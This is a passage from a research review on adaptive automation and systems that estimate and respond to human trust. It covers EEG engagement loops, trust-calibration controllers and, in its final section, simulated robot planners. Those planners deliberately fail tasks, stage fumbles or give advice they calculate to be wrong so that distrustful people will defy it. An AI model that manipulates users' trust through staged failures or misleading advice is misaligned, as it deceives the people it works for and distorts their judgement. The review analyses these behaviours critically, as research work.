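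The original rule was flawed because it responded to whether the index was rising or falling and ignored its level. If a very drowsy operator became slightly less drowsy, the computer would take the task away. Later versions compared the index with the operator's own baseline. *Evaluation of a Psychophysiologically Controlled Adaptive Automation System* (Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues, 2000) reports three experiments, including longer runs with each kind of rule. With both kinds of rule, people tracked better under negative feedback than under positive feedback.

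But positive feedback is a poor baseline. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues point out in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* that it drives engagement towards extremes. The difference may therefore arise because positive feedback harms people, not because negative feedback helps them. Negative feedback also produces more switches, and frequent switching may itself help. In a 1995 experiment without a brain sensor, six pilots tracked better when control switched between pilot and automation every 15 seconds than when it switched every 30 or 60.

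### What a yoked control rules out

Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, separated the effect of the brain signal from the effect of the switching. In the adaptive group, each participant's EEG controlled the switches between manual and automatic periods. Each of these participants had a yoked partner, who received the same sequence of periods regardless of their own EEG. A third group had a random schedule with a similar number of switches. Everyone completed two 16-minute trials, and the adaptive group had negative feedback in one and positive feedback in the other. The table gives averages over both trials, and lower numbers are better.

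| Group (12 people each) | What determined the switches | Tracking error | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | The participant's own EEG | 8.55 | 63.70 |
| Yoked | An adaptive participant's recorded switches | 11.06 | 88.04 |
| Control | A random schedule | 10.45 | 88.50 |

The adaptive group did best under negative feedback, with less tracking error and lower workload than any group in any other condition. The system switched about 69 times in that trial, or once every 14 seconds, compared with 51 times under positive feedback. Frequent switching doesn't explain the improvement, because the yoked partners had the same switches and spent the same time steering but didn't improve as much. Practice and the novelty of wearing electrodes can't explain the gap either, since both groups had them. The groups differed in whether the switches matched the participant's own brain activity.

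This is the best evidence in favour of the loop, though it has weaknesses. The difference in tracking between the three groups only just reached statistical significance. Part of the gap may also come from yoking making people track worse, because they can lose the joystick just as they are tracking well. Bailey and colleagues cite a separate comparison in which the adaptive system improved performance by about 15% over fully manual tracking, so harm from yoking is less likely to explain the whole gap.

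It is also unclear whether the loop kept engagement near the middle, as its designers intended. Under negative feedback, the index averaged about 8.2 in manual mode and 11.5 in automatic mode. Under positive feedback, the averages were only slightly further apart, at 11.9 in manual mode and 8.1 in automatic mode. The rule almost guarantees this reversal, because under positive feedback the participant has manual control only while the index is above the baseline. Prinzel and colleagues nevertheless treat it as confirmation that the index behaved as expected.

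Two other yoked experiments gave less support to the brain signal. Freeman used a vigilance task in which 70 people in seven groups watched pairs of lines flash on a screen for 40 minutes and looked for the occasional taller pair. The EEG index set whether the lines appeared 6, 20 or 60 times a minute. By the end, the negative-feedback group was detecting targets better than the positive-feedback group, but so were its yoked partners. Freeman tentatively suggests that the changes of pace may themselves have improved performance. In a second experiment, with 40 students, the index controlled how easy the targets were to see. The number of changes did not differ significantly between negative and positive feedback, so the index failed the reversal test it had passed in the tracking task.

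Bailey and colleagues returned to the tracking task and added other cockpit duties, such as managing fuel. They analysed 36 of 40 students, half with a working EEG loop and half yoked. The two groups did not differ significantly in tracking, fuel management or workload. Participants also had to watch an automatic system that was supposed to correct faulty gauges but sometimes failed. Of these experiments, this one came closest to measuring whether people reject a machine's wrong output. The EEG group caught 87% of the failures and the yoked group 77%, but results varied so much between people that the difference was not significant.

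In one encouraging exception, participants whose questionnaire answers suggested complacency about automation remembered the instrument readings better when their own EEG drove the system. However, this was one positive result among many comparisons, and remembering instrument readings is not the same as catching errors.

In a second experiment, Bailey and colleagues let participants press a button whenever they wanted ten seconds of automation. These participants rated their workload at 73.5, compared with 58.6 for people using the EEG loop in the first experiment. The researchers see this as an advantage of sensing, since an operator who is already busy does not have to decide when to ask for help. But the yoked participants in the two experiments, who had no influence over when the automation switched on or off, gave ratings of 63.3 and 60.5, so a fixed schedule may spare people nearly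 as much effort as a brain sensor.

Current studies still need this kind of control. In *Evaluating Closed-Loop EEG Feedback for Simulated Prosthetic Vision in Immersive VR* (2026), some participants saw values from their own EEG after each trial, while a sham group saw the same display with random numbers. Average error fell by 7.18 degrees with real feedback and by 6.86 degrees with sham feedback. Without the sham group, improvement from ordinary practice would have looked like a benefit of the EEG feedback.

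### The 2025 flight trainer

The gap between what people like and what helps them is clearest in a Dutch experiment released in December 2025. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 novice military pilots in a simulator with five levels of difficulty, from clear weather to heavy fog with a false horizon. Each pilot flew five two-minute trials in a fixed order from easiest to hardest, and five adaptive trials that began at the middle level. After each adaptive trial, a classifier used the pilot's EEG to label their workload as high or low, and the next trial became one level easier or harder. Two of the classifier's ten inputs were NASA's engagement index, each measured at a single electrode.

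Adaptive and fixed training did not differ significantly in flight performance or in the pilots' own ratings of workload, engagement and simulator sickness. After the experimenters explained how the two sessions had differed, ten of the 15 pilots said they preferred the adaptive one.

The lack of improvement is stronger evidence about this prototype than about EEG loops in general. The classifier had been right 78% of the time on recordings from six other pilots, but that earlier experiment raised workload with a listening task, while the new one used fog. For five of the 15 pilots, the classifier gave the same answer on every trial. Under the switching rule, such a pilot would reach the easiest or hardest level after two changes and stay there, regardless of their brain activity. The sample was also small. The 95% confidence interval for the share of variation in performance associated with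 the type of training ran from 0 to 29%, which is consistent with either a useful effect or none.

The preference is even harder to interpret. No pilot had noticed that the difficulty followed their workload, and the experimenters told them it did before asking which session they preferred. One pilot liked the adaptive version because you "do not know what's to come", but a shuffled order would have had the same effect without EEG. Another said, after being told, that they could recognize how the simulator had adapted. If pilots had no preference on average, a split at least as uneven as ten to five would occur about 30% of the time. Van Weelden and colleagues recommend that future studies include a sham-adaptive order, which looks adaptive but ignores the EEG.

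A developer who had only asked the pilots in this experiment which version they liked would have reported a success that the flight data did not support, since the pilots flew about equally well in both sessions. For the same reason, users' approval of a trust-sensing assistant cannot replace the two measures of calibrated reliance. The experiment does not show that people enjoy having a machine respond to their brains, or that the adaptive trainer pleased pilots at the expense of their flying. It also provides no direct evidence about trust, because nobody measured it.

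### What carries over to trust

Researchers could test a trust-sensing assistant with nearly the same yoked design. Pairs of users would see the same cases in the same order. The assistant would respond to one user's physiological signals, and the other would receive the same explanations and reassurances at the same moments. If both accepted good advice and rejected bad advice equally well, sensing would have added no benefit beyond that of the messages themselves. The design does not depend on EEG. A symposium organised by Boucsein, Miyake and Fairclough (2005), *Real-Time Psychophysiological Measures for Adaptive Automation Systems*, included a yoked study of 30 people that used heart, breathing, skin-conductance and eye signals, which are closer to what a watch or camera could record.

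The experiments also give reason not to treat a higher reading as a better one. None was designed to maximize engagement, and nobody benefited when the index rose. In Freeman's vigilance task, the positive-feedback group and its yoked partners had the highest index values but were among the worst at detecting targets by the end. Two other groups watched the lines at a constant pace. The group that saw 60 pairs a minute had a higher index than the group that saw six, but it found a smaller share of the targets. A program rewarded for raising the index would have chosen the faster pace. A fast stream of lines is both more arousing and harder to search, so these results do not prove that high engagement itself causes errors, but they do show that an action can raise the reading while making the person's job harder.

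The way these feedback loops influenced people applies less well to assistants that give advice. NASA's system raised engagement by giving the participant control of the joystick, and it could take that control back a few seconds later. An assistant that gives advice influences the user mainly through what it says. The nurse will remember a firm assurance that the dose is safe after the message has left the screen, so the assistant cannot undo its effect by switching modes.

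The largest difference is in the target, which in these experiments was a middle level of engagement. That is a plausible goal for a whole flight, because a bored pilot misses things and an overloaded one makes mistakes, but the researchers chose the level for convenience. Prinzel and colleagues used each person's average index while sitting quietly, first with eyes open and then with eyes closed, and people may not track best at that level.

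No single level of trust would suit every recommendation. If an assistant held the nurse's trust at 50 out of 100, she would be too doubtful about correct doses and too accepting of wrong ones. Holding it at 80, to match the assistant's average reliability, would also fail, as the example of Anna and Ben showed. The target would have to change with the evidence for each recommendation. If the nurse justifiably lost trust because the kidney test turned out to be three weeks old, an assistant with a fixed target would try to restore her trust.

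## Do existing trust-adaptive systems maximize trust or calibrate it?

Several research groups have built or designed systems that respond to users' trust rather than to their engagement or workload. Designers score most of these systems on correct decisions, appropriate reliance, safety or user satisfaction, and treat trust as something that helps or hinders those aims, without trying to maximize it. However, the systems estimate trust from people's behaviour or their answers to questions, not from skin conductance, heart rate or brain activity. Their results therefore provide evidence about how a machine might respond to trust, but little about sensing trust in the body.

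### A robot that is right 70% of the time

The most fully documented example comes from the Purdue group that built the 2018 trust sensor. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes an online game in which people search 15 buildings per mission as fast as they can. Half of the buildings contain gunmen. Before entering each building, the player chooses light armour, which allows a 3-second search, or heavy armour, which slows it to 7 seconds. A player who meets gunmen while wearing light armour is injured and loses another 20 seconds. A robot surveys the building first and recommends light or heavy armour. It is right 70% of the time, and its errors are as likely to be false alarms as missed gunmen. Players do not know how often it is wrong.

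The researchers varied the robot's transparency, or how much of the evidence behind its recommendation it showed. At low transparency, players saw only whether the robot had detected gunmen and which armour it recommended. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensor had registered. High transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building, which players could judge for themselves. The nurse with the antibiotic would see only the dose at low transparency, but would also see the kidney test and its date at high transparency.

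To collect data for a model of trust, the researchers had 221 people play one mission at each level, in random order. They dropped 25 who took more than about 40 seconds on at least one response and had probably stopped paying attention, leaving 196.

### Trust as a hidden state

The model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard tool for choosing actions when something important can only be inferred. In it, the player's trust and workload are each either low or high at any moment. The program estimates both from whether the player agrees with the robot and how long the player takes to answer, on the assumption that trust affects only agreement and workload affects only response time. The chance of moving from one state to another depends on which armour the robot recommends, whether its last recommendation was right, and how much evidence it shows, which is the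 only one of the three that the program controls.

After every answer the program updates its belief, the probability it assigns to each state:

b′(s′) = p(o | s′) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s), divided by the total over all states.

The sum gives the predicted probability of each possible new player state s′, given the old belief b and the robot's action a. The program then multiplies each of these by the probability of the observed answer o in that state, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

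The program's trust estimate measures reliance more than felt trust, because it is little more than a record of whether the player took the last piece of advice. In the fitted model, a player in the high-trust state agrees with the robot 97.87% of the time, and a player in the low-trust state disagrees 99.71% of the time. If the program predicts a 60% chance of high trust before an answer, that estimate rises to 99.8% when the player agrees and drops to about 3% when the player disagrees.

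### What the reward counts

The program chooses how much evidence to show so as to maximize a reward over the coming buildings:

R = ζR_T + (1 − ζ)R_W.

The workload term R_W is the negative of the expected response time, which is about 0.7 seconds in the low-workload state and 3.0 seconds in the high-workload state. The trust term R_T is the negative of the time a player can expect to lose through their choice of armour, so it does not reward trust itself. The weight ζ sets how much good choices matter compared with quick ones.

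Under this reward, high trust helps only when it leads the person to the choice with the lower average time penalty, which depends on the robot's recommendation. When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen. Under the paper's penalties, obeying then adds 9.0 seconds on average (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), while wearing heavy armour adds 7. When the robot recommends heavy armour, the same penalties give 7 seconds for obeying and an average of 17 for wearing light armour (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 23). The expected reward is therefore higher when the person doubts a light-armour recommendation and trusts a heavy-armour one. Accordingly, Akash and colleagues report that, with equal weights, their program always tries to raise trust when the robot recommends heavy armour.

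This is closer to calibrating trust than to maximizing it, but the planner adjusts trust only to the type of recommendation, and calibrated reliance also requires players to tell good recommendations from bad ones. In the planner's model, the chance that a player agrees depends on their trust and not on whether the recommendation is right, so every player resembles Anna, the invented user who accepted good and bad advice at the same rate. Thermal images can make such a player more sceptical of light-armour advice in general, but cannot help them tell a safe building from a dangerous one. The lowest average cost the model allows is therefore 7.0 seconds, which is the cost of using heavy armour in every building. Real players could look at the images and do better, and the later experiments scored their actual choices.

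### What the controller did, and whether it helped

The researchers computed three policies. With ζ at 0.50, a second lost in a building counts the same as a second spent deciding. The program never shows the thermal images under this policy, because they slow people down, and it mostly uses medium transparency. With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, a second lost in a building counts about 10 or 19 times as much as a second spent deciding, and the program shows the images when its estimated probability that the player's trust is high is close to 1.

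In most of the situations the researchers modelled, the thermal images were the level of evidence most likely to move a player from high trust to low. The two policies still show them to the people most likely to accept a bad recommendation without checking it, which a program rewarded for trust would have little reason to do.

The researchers then tested the policies on new players. One experiment, with 100 people after exclusions, compared the 0.50 and 0.95 policies with constant high transparency. The other, with 97, compared the 0.91 policy with constant medium and constant high transparency. Constant high transparency led to the best armour choices but slow responses, while constant low transparency led to faster responses but the worst choices. All three adaptive policies fell between them on both measures. The 0.91 policy led to better but slower choices than constant medium transparency.

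So the controller offers a way to trade accuracy against speed, but the experiments do not show that responding to a player's trust improved the trade-off. Any mix of high and low transparency, even a random one, would probably produce accuracy and speed between those of constant high and constant low transparency. Neither experiment included a yoked group, in which each player receives the sequence of transparency levels generated for another player. They also did not compare the controller with a simpler rule that ignores trust and shows the images whenever the robot recommends light armour, which is when mistakes are serious.

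The comparison with low transparency is even weaker, because only the original 196 players, a different sample, experienced it. The researchers also point out that they fitted their model to missions with constant transparency, whereas the live policies sometimes changed transparency quickly from one building to the next, which may itself affect trust and workload.

### If the reward were trust

The same game shows what would go wrong if a designer replaced R_T with a reward for high trust. The table gives the average seconds per building for three ways of using the robot. These averages are calculated from the published penalties, not measured in an experiment, and they exclude the time people spend deciding.

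| Player's strategy | After light-armour advice | After heavy-armour advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey the robot | 9.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Always wear heavy armour | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Obey only when the robot is right | 4.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

A player who trusts the robot completely does worse than one who ignores it and wears heavy armour everywhere. Obeying the robot leads to the right choice of armour in 70% of buildings, compared with 50% for always wearing heavy armour, but needless heavy armour wastes only 4 seconds, while wrongly choosing light armour wastes 16. If the robot were right with probability *p*, always obeying it would take an average of 15 − 10*p* seconds per building, which would beat always wearing heavy armour only if *p* were above 80%. A program rewarded for trust would try just as hard to raise it when the robot was right 70% of the time as when it was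 right 90% of the time, because its reward does not depend on *p*.

In the fitted model, when the robot's last recommendation had been right, low transparency was the level most likely to keep a trusting player trusting. It was usually the worst level for winning over a player who distrusted the robot. A trust-maximizing program would therefore tend to show more evidence to doubters and withhold it once they were convinced. It would show the nurse the kidney test, for example, only until she stopped asking for it. The policies with ζ at 0.91 and 0.95 instead show convinced players the evidence.

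### What other systems aim for

*Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) applies a similar model to a car that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. Its stated goal is to match trust to the car's reliability "rather than to maximize human trust". The program infers trust from whether drivers leave the car in control and workload from where they look, then decides whether to display augmented-reality cues over the scene. Akash and colleagues argue that showing more information is less often the right choice here than in an advice game, because the car is already acting and a driver busy reading cues may take over too late.

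Other planners treat trust as one consideration among several. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) designed a route planner whose reward was meant to promote safety and user satisfaction. They used 100 people's questionnaire answers about driving videos to model how trust changes, then compared two routes in a simulator with 22 people, 11 on each. Those on the trust-aware route generally gave more positive answers afterwards. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, by Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023), a robot earns trust early so that it can later follow more efficient plans with less supervision.

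Sheng and colleagues assumed that their car could handle every pedestrian, obstacle and oncoming truck safely, although drivers did not know this. Drivers cannot trust such a car too much, so a planner that calibrates trust would aim for the same level as one that maximizes it. An experiment can distinguish the two objectives only if the machine sometimes makes mistakes.

Satisfaction is also a poor substitute for calibrated reliance. Lu Feng, who also worked on the route planner, treats appropriate reliance as the objective in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), a later review of cars that converse with their drivers. Feng notes that passengers can rate a car favourably while trying to get around its refusal to speed. A driver who says "I'm ready" to take the wheel may be expressing confidence in the car or just cooperating, and neither shows that the driver can take control.

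According to *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025), experiments on trust in AI usually aim to improve the joint performance of the human and machine. That is a better target than trust or satisfaction, but it can still hide over-trust, as with Anna and Ben.

A decision aid from the University of Southern California comes closest to targeting both rates that define calibrated reliance. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had people answer each of 30 questions first alone and then with an AI's advice. After each question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The ratings predicted their next mistakes. Doctors working on diagnoses accepted 26% of the AI's wrong answers when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct answers when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

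The assistant explained why its answer might be right when the last trust rating was below 5, and why it might be wrong when the rating was above 8. Researchers tested this on science questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, giving 30 people the adaptive version and 30 people advice that did not adapt. The results cover questions where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. When trust was low, people with the adaptive version accepted 55.6% of correct advice, compared with 34.9% for the comparison group. When trust was high, they rejected 57.6% of wrong advice, compared with 43.6%.

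This is better evidence for adapting to trust than the armour game provides, because the researchers also tried showing the explanations every time. With a simulated AI, constant supporting explanations helped less than adaptive ones and made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate than no explanations. Another version displayed a message that the AI was thinking when trust was low, although it did no extra reasoning, and people still rejected about as much good advice as before.

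Some of the improvement may still have other causes. The explanations could change later trust ratings, so the moments of low trust in the two groups may have involved different kinds of people or questions of different difficulty. The researchers also did not test explanations at randomly chosen moments, which would have shown whether the trust rating was needed to time them. The rule treats any rating above 8 as a reason for doubt, however accurate the AI is. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

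| System | How it estimates trust | What it changes | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash and colleagues, armour game | Agreement with the robot | Evidence shown | Correct, quick decisions |
| Akash and colleagues, driving | Whether the driver leaves the car in control | Augmented-reality cues | Trust that matches reliability |
| Sheng and colleagues | Ratings and button presses | Route | Safety and satisfaction |
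| Zahedi and Sreedharan | The supervisor's own report | Choice between expected and cheaper plans | Team goals at lower cost |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | Ratings from 0 to 10 | Explanations and pauses | Fewer wrong acceptances and rejections |

A machine can also adapt to a person without trying to change their trust. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, suggest that a car could warn drivers earlier if they trust it too much, giving them more time to take over. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, propose a car that monitors the driver's drowsiness, distraction and workload and adjusts how much of the driving it does to reduce risk. Neither team has built its adaptive car. Both ideas are attractive because if the car misjudged the driver's state, it would not try to talk them out of a justified doubt, though it could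 still give the wrong amount of help.

### Has anyone closed the loop through the body?

The 2018 paper on the Purdue sensor includes a diagram of a full loop, in which a machine would estimate trust from physiological signals, respond, and measure again, but Akash and colleagues built only the sensor. The 2020 controller did respond to trust, but it estimated trust from agreement and response time. Searches of one large preprint archive found no study that combined physiological sensing with such a response. None of the systems described here is a full physiological trust loop, though one may exist, since the searches would have missed work that was published only in journals or kept within companies.

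More recent studies also model trust without adapting a system to it. For *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) fitted 16 drivers with a heart-rate monitor, a skin-conductance sensor, a brain-imaging cap and eye-tracking glasses. Their published model uses none of these recordings and instead predicts trust from road conditions and the drivers' own reports. The simulated car did not adapt to the drivers. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) estimates a supervisor's trust from how well a team of search robots is performing, to monitor trust, not steer it. Ayoub and colleagues did predict trust from bodily signals in a simulator study. They suggest using their model to calibrate drivers' trust but say its predictions must improve first.

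Eye movements may be an exception. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) list ten earlier systems for estimating a user's mental state, seven of which estimate trust. None of the seven uses heart rate, skin conductance or brain activity, but a 2021 driving study by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues combines eye tracking with drivers' use of the automation. Jeevanandam and Jain also cite a paper called *Context-Adaptive Management of Drivers' Trust in Automated Vehicles*, whose title suggests a car that acts on its estimate of trust. If that estimate relies on eye tracking, the car would come close to sensing trust physiologically and acting on it, although drivers partly control their gaze, unlike their sweating or pulse.

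There are practical reasons to sense trust physiologically. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to replace users' trust ratings with estimates based on the course of the session, such as how often the AI had recently been right. The best estimate correlated with the ratings at only 0.51, and none was good at identifying the moments of very low or very high trust that were supposed to trigger an explanation. A sensor might detect those moments without users having to answer a question after every decision.

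Connecting the 2018 sensor to the 2020 controller would not be simple, however. Suppose the program predicts a 60% chance of high trust. The player's agreement raises this estimate to 99.8%, but a "trust" reading from the sensor would raise it only to about 81%, given the sensor's error rates in the laboratory. Under the policies that favour good decisions, the program shows the thermal images only when the estimate is close to 100%. With a weaker signal, the estimate would take longer to get that high, and over-trusting players could make more decisions before seeing the images.

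The controller's own actions would also disturb the readings. The sensor was trained on data from people looking at a screen that never responded to them. Seven thermal images give a player more to look at and think about, which can change brain activity and skin conductance even if trust stays the same. Feng recommends testing such predictors on ways of interacting absent from their training data, as well as on new people. For a trust sensor, that means checking its readings against players' reported trust while the controller is running, before the controller acts on them.

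## Do machines that plan around human trust manipulate it?

A machine that can predict how its actions will change a person's trust can use that prediction to steer the person. In simulations, planners rewarded only for good results have dropped bottles on purpose and given advice because people would probably defy it. Experiments with real people have shown milder behavior. In one, a robot gained cooperation by doing easy jobs well, and in another, a program disturbed a balancing task so that people would take over. None of these machines measured trust physiologically. Most estimated it from people's choices or from a record of successes and failures, so the evidence covers how a machine might act on an estimate of trust.

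### Starting with the bottles

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2020) studied a robot arm that clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. As the arm reaches for an object, a person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object by hand.

| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
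| The arm fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People see these points but not how reliable the arm is. If it succeeds with probability *p*, letting it take the glass is worth 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* is over 75%. Letting it take a bottle can't lose any points.

The planner, called the trust-POMDP, treats trust as a hidden state from 1 to 7, much as the transparency controller in the armour game did. Data from 222 people online taught it how trust changes after a success, a failure or an intervention, and how trust affects the decision to step in. In the model, a trust level θ determines *b*, the chance of success that the person gives the arm, and *b* determines *P*, the probability that the person lets it continue:

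*b* = S(γθ + η)

*P* = S(*b* × points for success + (1 − *b*) × points for failure).

The function S(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability, and the researchers fitted γ and η separately for each object. A person who gives the arm a 60% chance of succeeding with the glass lets it continue only 14% of the time, but at a 90% chance the person lets it continue 86% of the time. With a bottle, a person who gives the arm a 60% chance lets it continue 65% of the time. The planner can therefore use the bottles to raise trust before the arm reaches for the glass.

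Chen and colleagues tested this on 201 people who watched videos online and 20 who worked beside a real arm. The arm never failed. For about half the participants, it followed the trust-POMDP, which started with the bottles and left the glass until last. For the others, it ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first. People in the trust-POMDP group stepped in when the arm went for the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in the laboratory, and their teams scored significantly more in both settings.

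This is good evidence that the order of the objects matters, but weaker evidence that the arm needed a model of trust. A fixed rule of taking the safest objects first would have produced much the same order, and the researchers did not test one. Average reported trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues explain this partly by the larger effect of early successes, which let trust in the other group catch up. Because the arm never failed, every intervention was a mistake, and the experiments could measure only whether people accepted good actions, not whether they would have rejected bad ones.

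### Failing on purpose

The researchers used a simulation to see what the planner would do with a less reliable arm, one that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting this arm try to move the glass is worth −7.8 points on average, so the person should always step in. The researchers also gave the planner the option of failing deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3, so that failing with a bottle lost little reward.

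The planner that maximized the team's score first sent the arm to the can to test the simulated person's trust. If the person stepped in, the planner inferred that trust was already low and sent the arm to the glass without any deliberate failures. If the person let the arm continue, the planner inferred that trust was high and made the arm fail with all three bottles before sending it to the glass. By then, the person was more likely to step in.

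A second planner maximized trust instead. It sent the arm to the glass first, when trust was lowest and the person was most likely to intervene, because an intervention would keep the person from seeing a failure. If the arm did drop the glass, trust would fall less than it would have later. Over 10,000 simulated runs for each planner, the trust-maximizing planner scored −1.65 on average and the performance-maximizing planner scored −1.36.

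Both scores are negative because the simulated people still often let the arm take the glass. If they had always moved the glass themselves and left the rest to the arm, the team would have scored 2.9. A notice that the arm usually drops glasses might have brought the team much closer to that score than three staged failures did. Chen and colleagues did not give the planner this option because their arm could not speak.

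The staged failures also mislead the person about what the robot can do. The model represents trust in the whole robot as a single number, so the planner can lower trust in the arm's handling of glasses by making it fumble bottles, which it can move safely. The person then makes the right decision about the glass for a false reason, and may start moving bottles by hand as well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single number may be too simple.

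Nobody has tested this policy on people, though there is evidence about parts of it. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 326 people bet either on a robot in a video or on a coin toss. On a scale from −5 (sure of the coin) to 5 (sure of the robot), confidence in the robot fell by 3.4 points on average after people saw it fail to grip a bottle. When it confidently threw away a reusable thermos instead of the bottle, confidence did not fall, and 42% of viewers counted the task as done. After two further successes, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. A staged fumble would therefore probably lower trust, but only briefly. However, participants were betting on the same task they had just seen fail, whereas the table-clearing plan works only if doubts about bottles carry over to a glass.

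*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* reports that after a failed grasp, people trusted a robot more if it showed that it was aware of the failure.

In this 2026 study, partial awareness helped about as much as full awareness. A planner optimizing for lower trust might therefore stage failures and make the robot seem completely unaware of them.

### Advice meant to be defied

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, show that a planner's behaviour can depend heavily on what it assumes about distrustful people. Their study is entirely simulated. A person and a robot search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and advises the person whether to wear heavy protective gear. A single penalty score combines health and time. Entering a dangerous site adds 61 points with gear and 110 without, while entering a safe site adds 50 with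 gear and 6 without.

The model represents trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over values from 0 to 1 shaped by two running totals. One total, α, grows by 10 when the robot's advice is right, and the other, β, grows by 20 when it is wrong, because failures affect trust more than successes do. Expected trust is α/(α + β). If α starts at 50 and β at 100, expected trust is 0.33. One piece of good advice raises it to 0.38, and one piece of bad advice lowers it to 0.29.

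In both of the paper's models of human behaviour, the person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to expected trust. Otherwise, the person ignores the robot and decides from an earlier, rougher estimate of the danger (the "disuse" model) or does the opposite of what the robot recommends (the "reverse psychology" model).

Suppose trust is 0.33 and the robot's scan suggests that the site is safe. Under reverse psychology, honest advice to leave the gear behind leads to the right choice 33% of the time, while advice to wear it leads to the right choice 67% of the time. The planner therefore gives the advice it calculates to be wrong. When that advice proves wrong, trust falls to 0.29, and reversed advice will work 71% of the time at the next site. Very low trust becomes as useful to the planner as very high trust, because the planner can predict the person's choice in either case.

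If people respond to low trust by ignoring the robot (disuse), the robot gains nothing by reversing its advice. Its advice doesn't change the choices of people who ignore it, and people who follow it do better when it is honest. But this protection depends on the planner rating the robot's information above the person's. When Guo and colleagues made the planner treat the person's earlier estimate as the better one, it assigned a higher value to low trust than to high trust, because a distrustful person would ignore the robot.

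It is unclear how often people behave as the reverse-psychology model assumes. Guo and colleagues cite research on reverse psychology between people, but did not test it with a robot. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) used the model to plan advice for 45 people, who each searched 100 simulated houses. Trust tended to rise after useful advice and fall after bad advice, but the study did not examine whether distrustful people chose the opposite because of the recommendation. With only two options, people who reject advice on their own judgement make the same choice as people who defy it. To tell these apart, researchers would have to show distrustful people the same evidence with different recommendations.

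People can learn to invert advice, as listeners in the music experiment did with the recommender that was usually wrong. A robot that kept giving reversed advice would also usually be wrong, so a sensible person would learn to do the opposite of what it said. The planner's assumption could therefore come true because the planner had acted on it.

### What a trust bonus buys

As a remedy, Guo and colleagues add a "trust-seeking" bonus to the task reward. The robot receives it whenever its recommendation matches what the person finds at the site. In this model, rewarding correct advice is the same as rewarding trust, because only the accuracy of the advice changes trust. The bonus is worth about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last, so it encourages the robot to build trust early.

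Each row of the table shows average results from 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and an initial trust of 0.33. A task reward closer to zero is better.

| How the person behaves | What the planner assumes | Bonus | Task reward | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | No | −768 | 0.22 |
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | Yes | −833 | 0.35 |
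| Disuse | Reverse psychology | No | −809 | 0.22 |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | Yes | −763 | 0.35 |
| Disuse | Disuse | No | −711 | 0.48 |

When people actually defy advice, the bonus makes the task reward about 8% worse, because the robot has to give honest advice that people will mostly defy. It would take five correct recommendations in a row to raise trust to 0.5. With an initial trust of 0.67, the bonus barely changes the reward, which falls from −798 to −801.

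Some manipulation remains even with the bonus. Without it, a final trust of 0.22 implies that the robot's advice was right at roughly 4 of the 15 sites. With the bonus, the advice is right at about 8 sites, compared with about 11 for a planner that assumes disuse and so has no reason to mislead. Guo and colleagues also found that reversed advice returned at the last site, where the robot has no future trust to gain.

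The bonus improves the task reward from −809 to −763 when the planner expects people to defy advice they distrust but they ignore it instead. A planner that correctly assumes people will ignore such advice does better still. Nobody has established that people defy robots in this way, so a designer has a practical reason, as well as an ethical one, not to build a planner that relies on it.

A follow-up, *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023), lets the designer limit how much performance to give up. The bonus at each step is γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where Φ gives a value to each state of trust, *s* and *s*′ are the states before and after the step, and γ slightly discounts later rewards. When the bonuses are added up over a mission, the values in between cancel, leaving only the first and last. A robot therefore gains nothing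 by repeatedly lowering trust and restoring it, and the designer can cap the lost task reward by limiting how much Φ can vary at the end. In simulation, a high cap led to honest advice in most states, while a low cap left more of the reversed advice in place.

### Pretending to be less able

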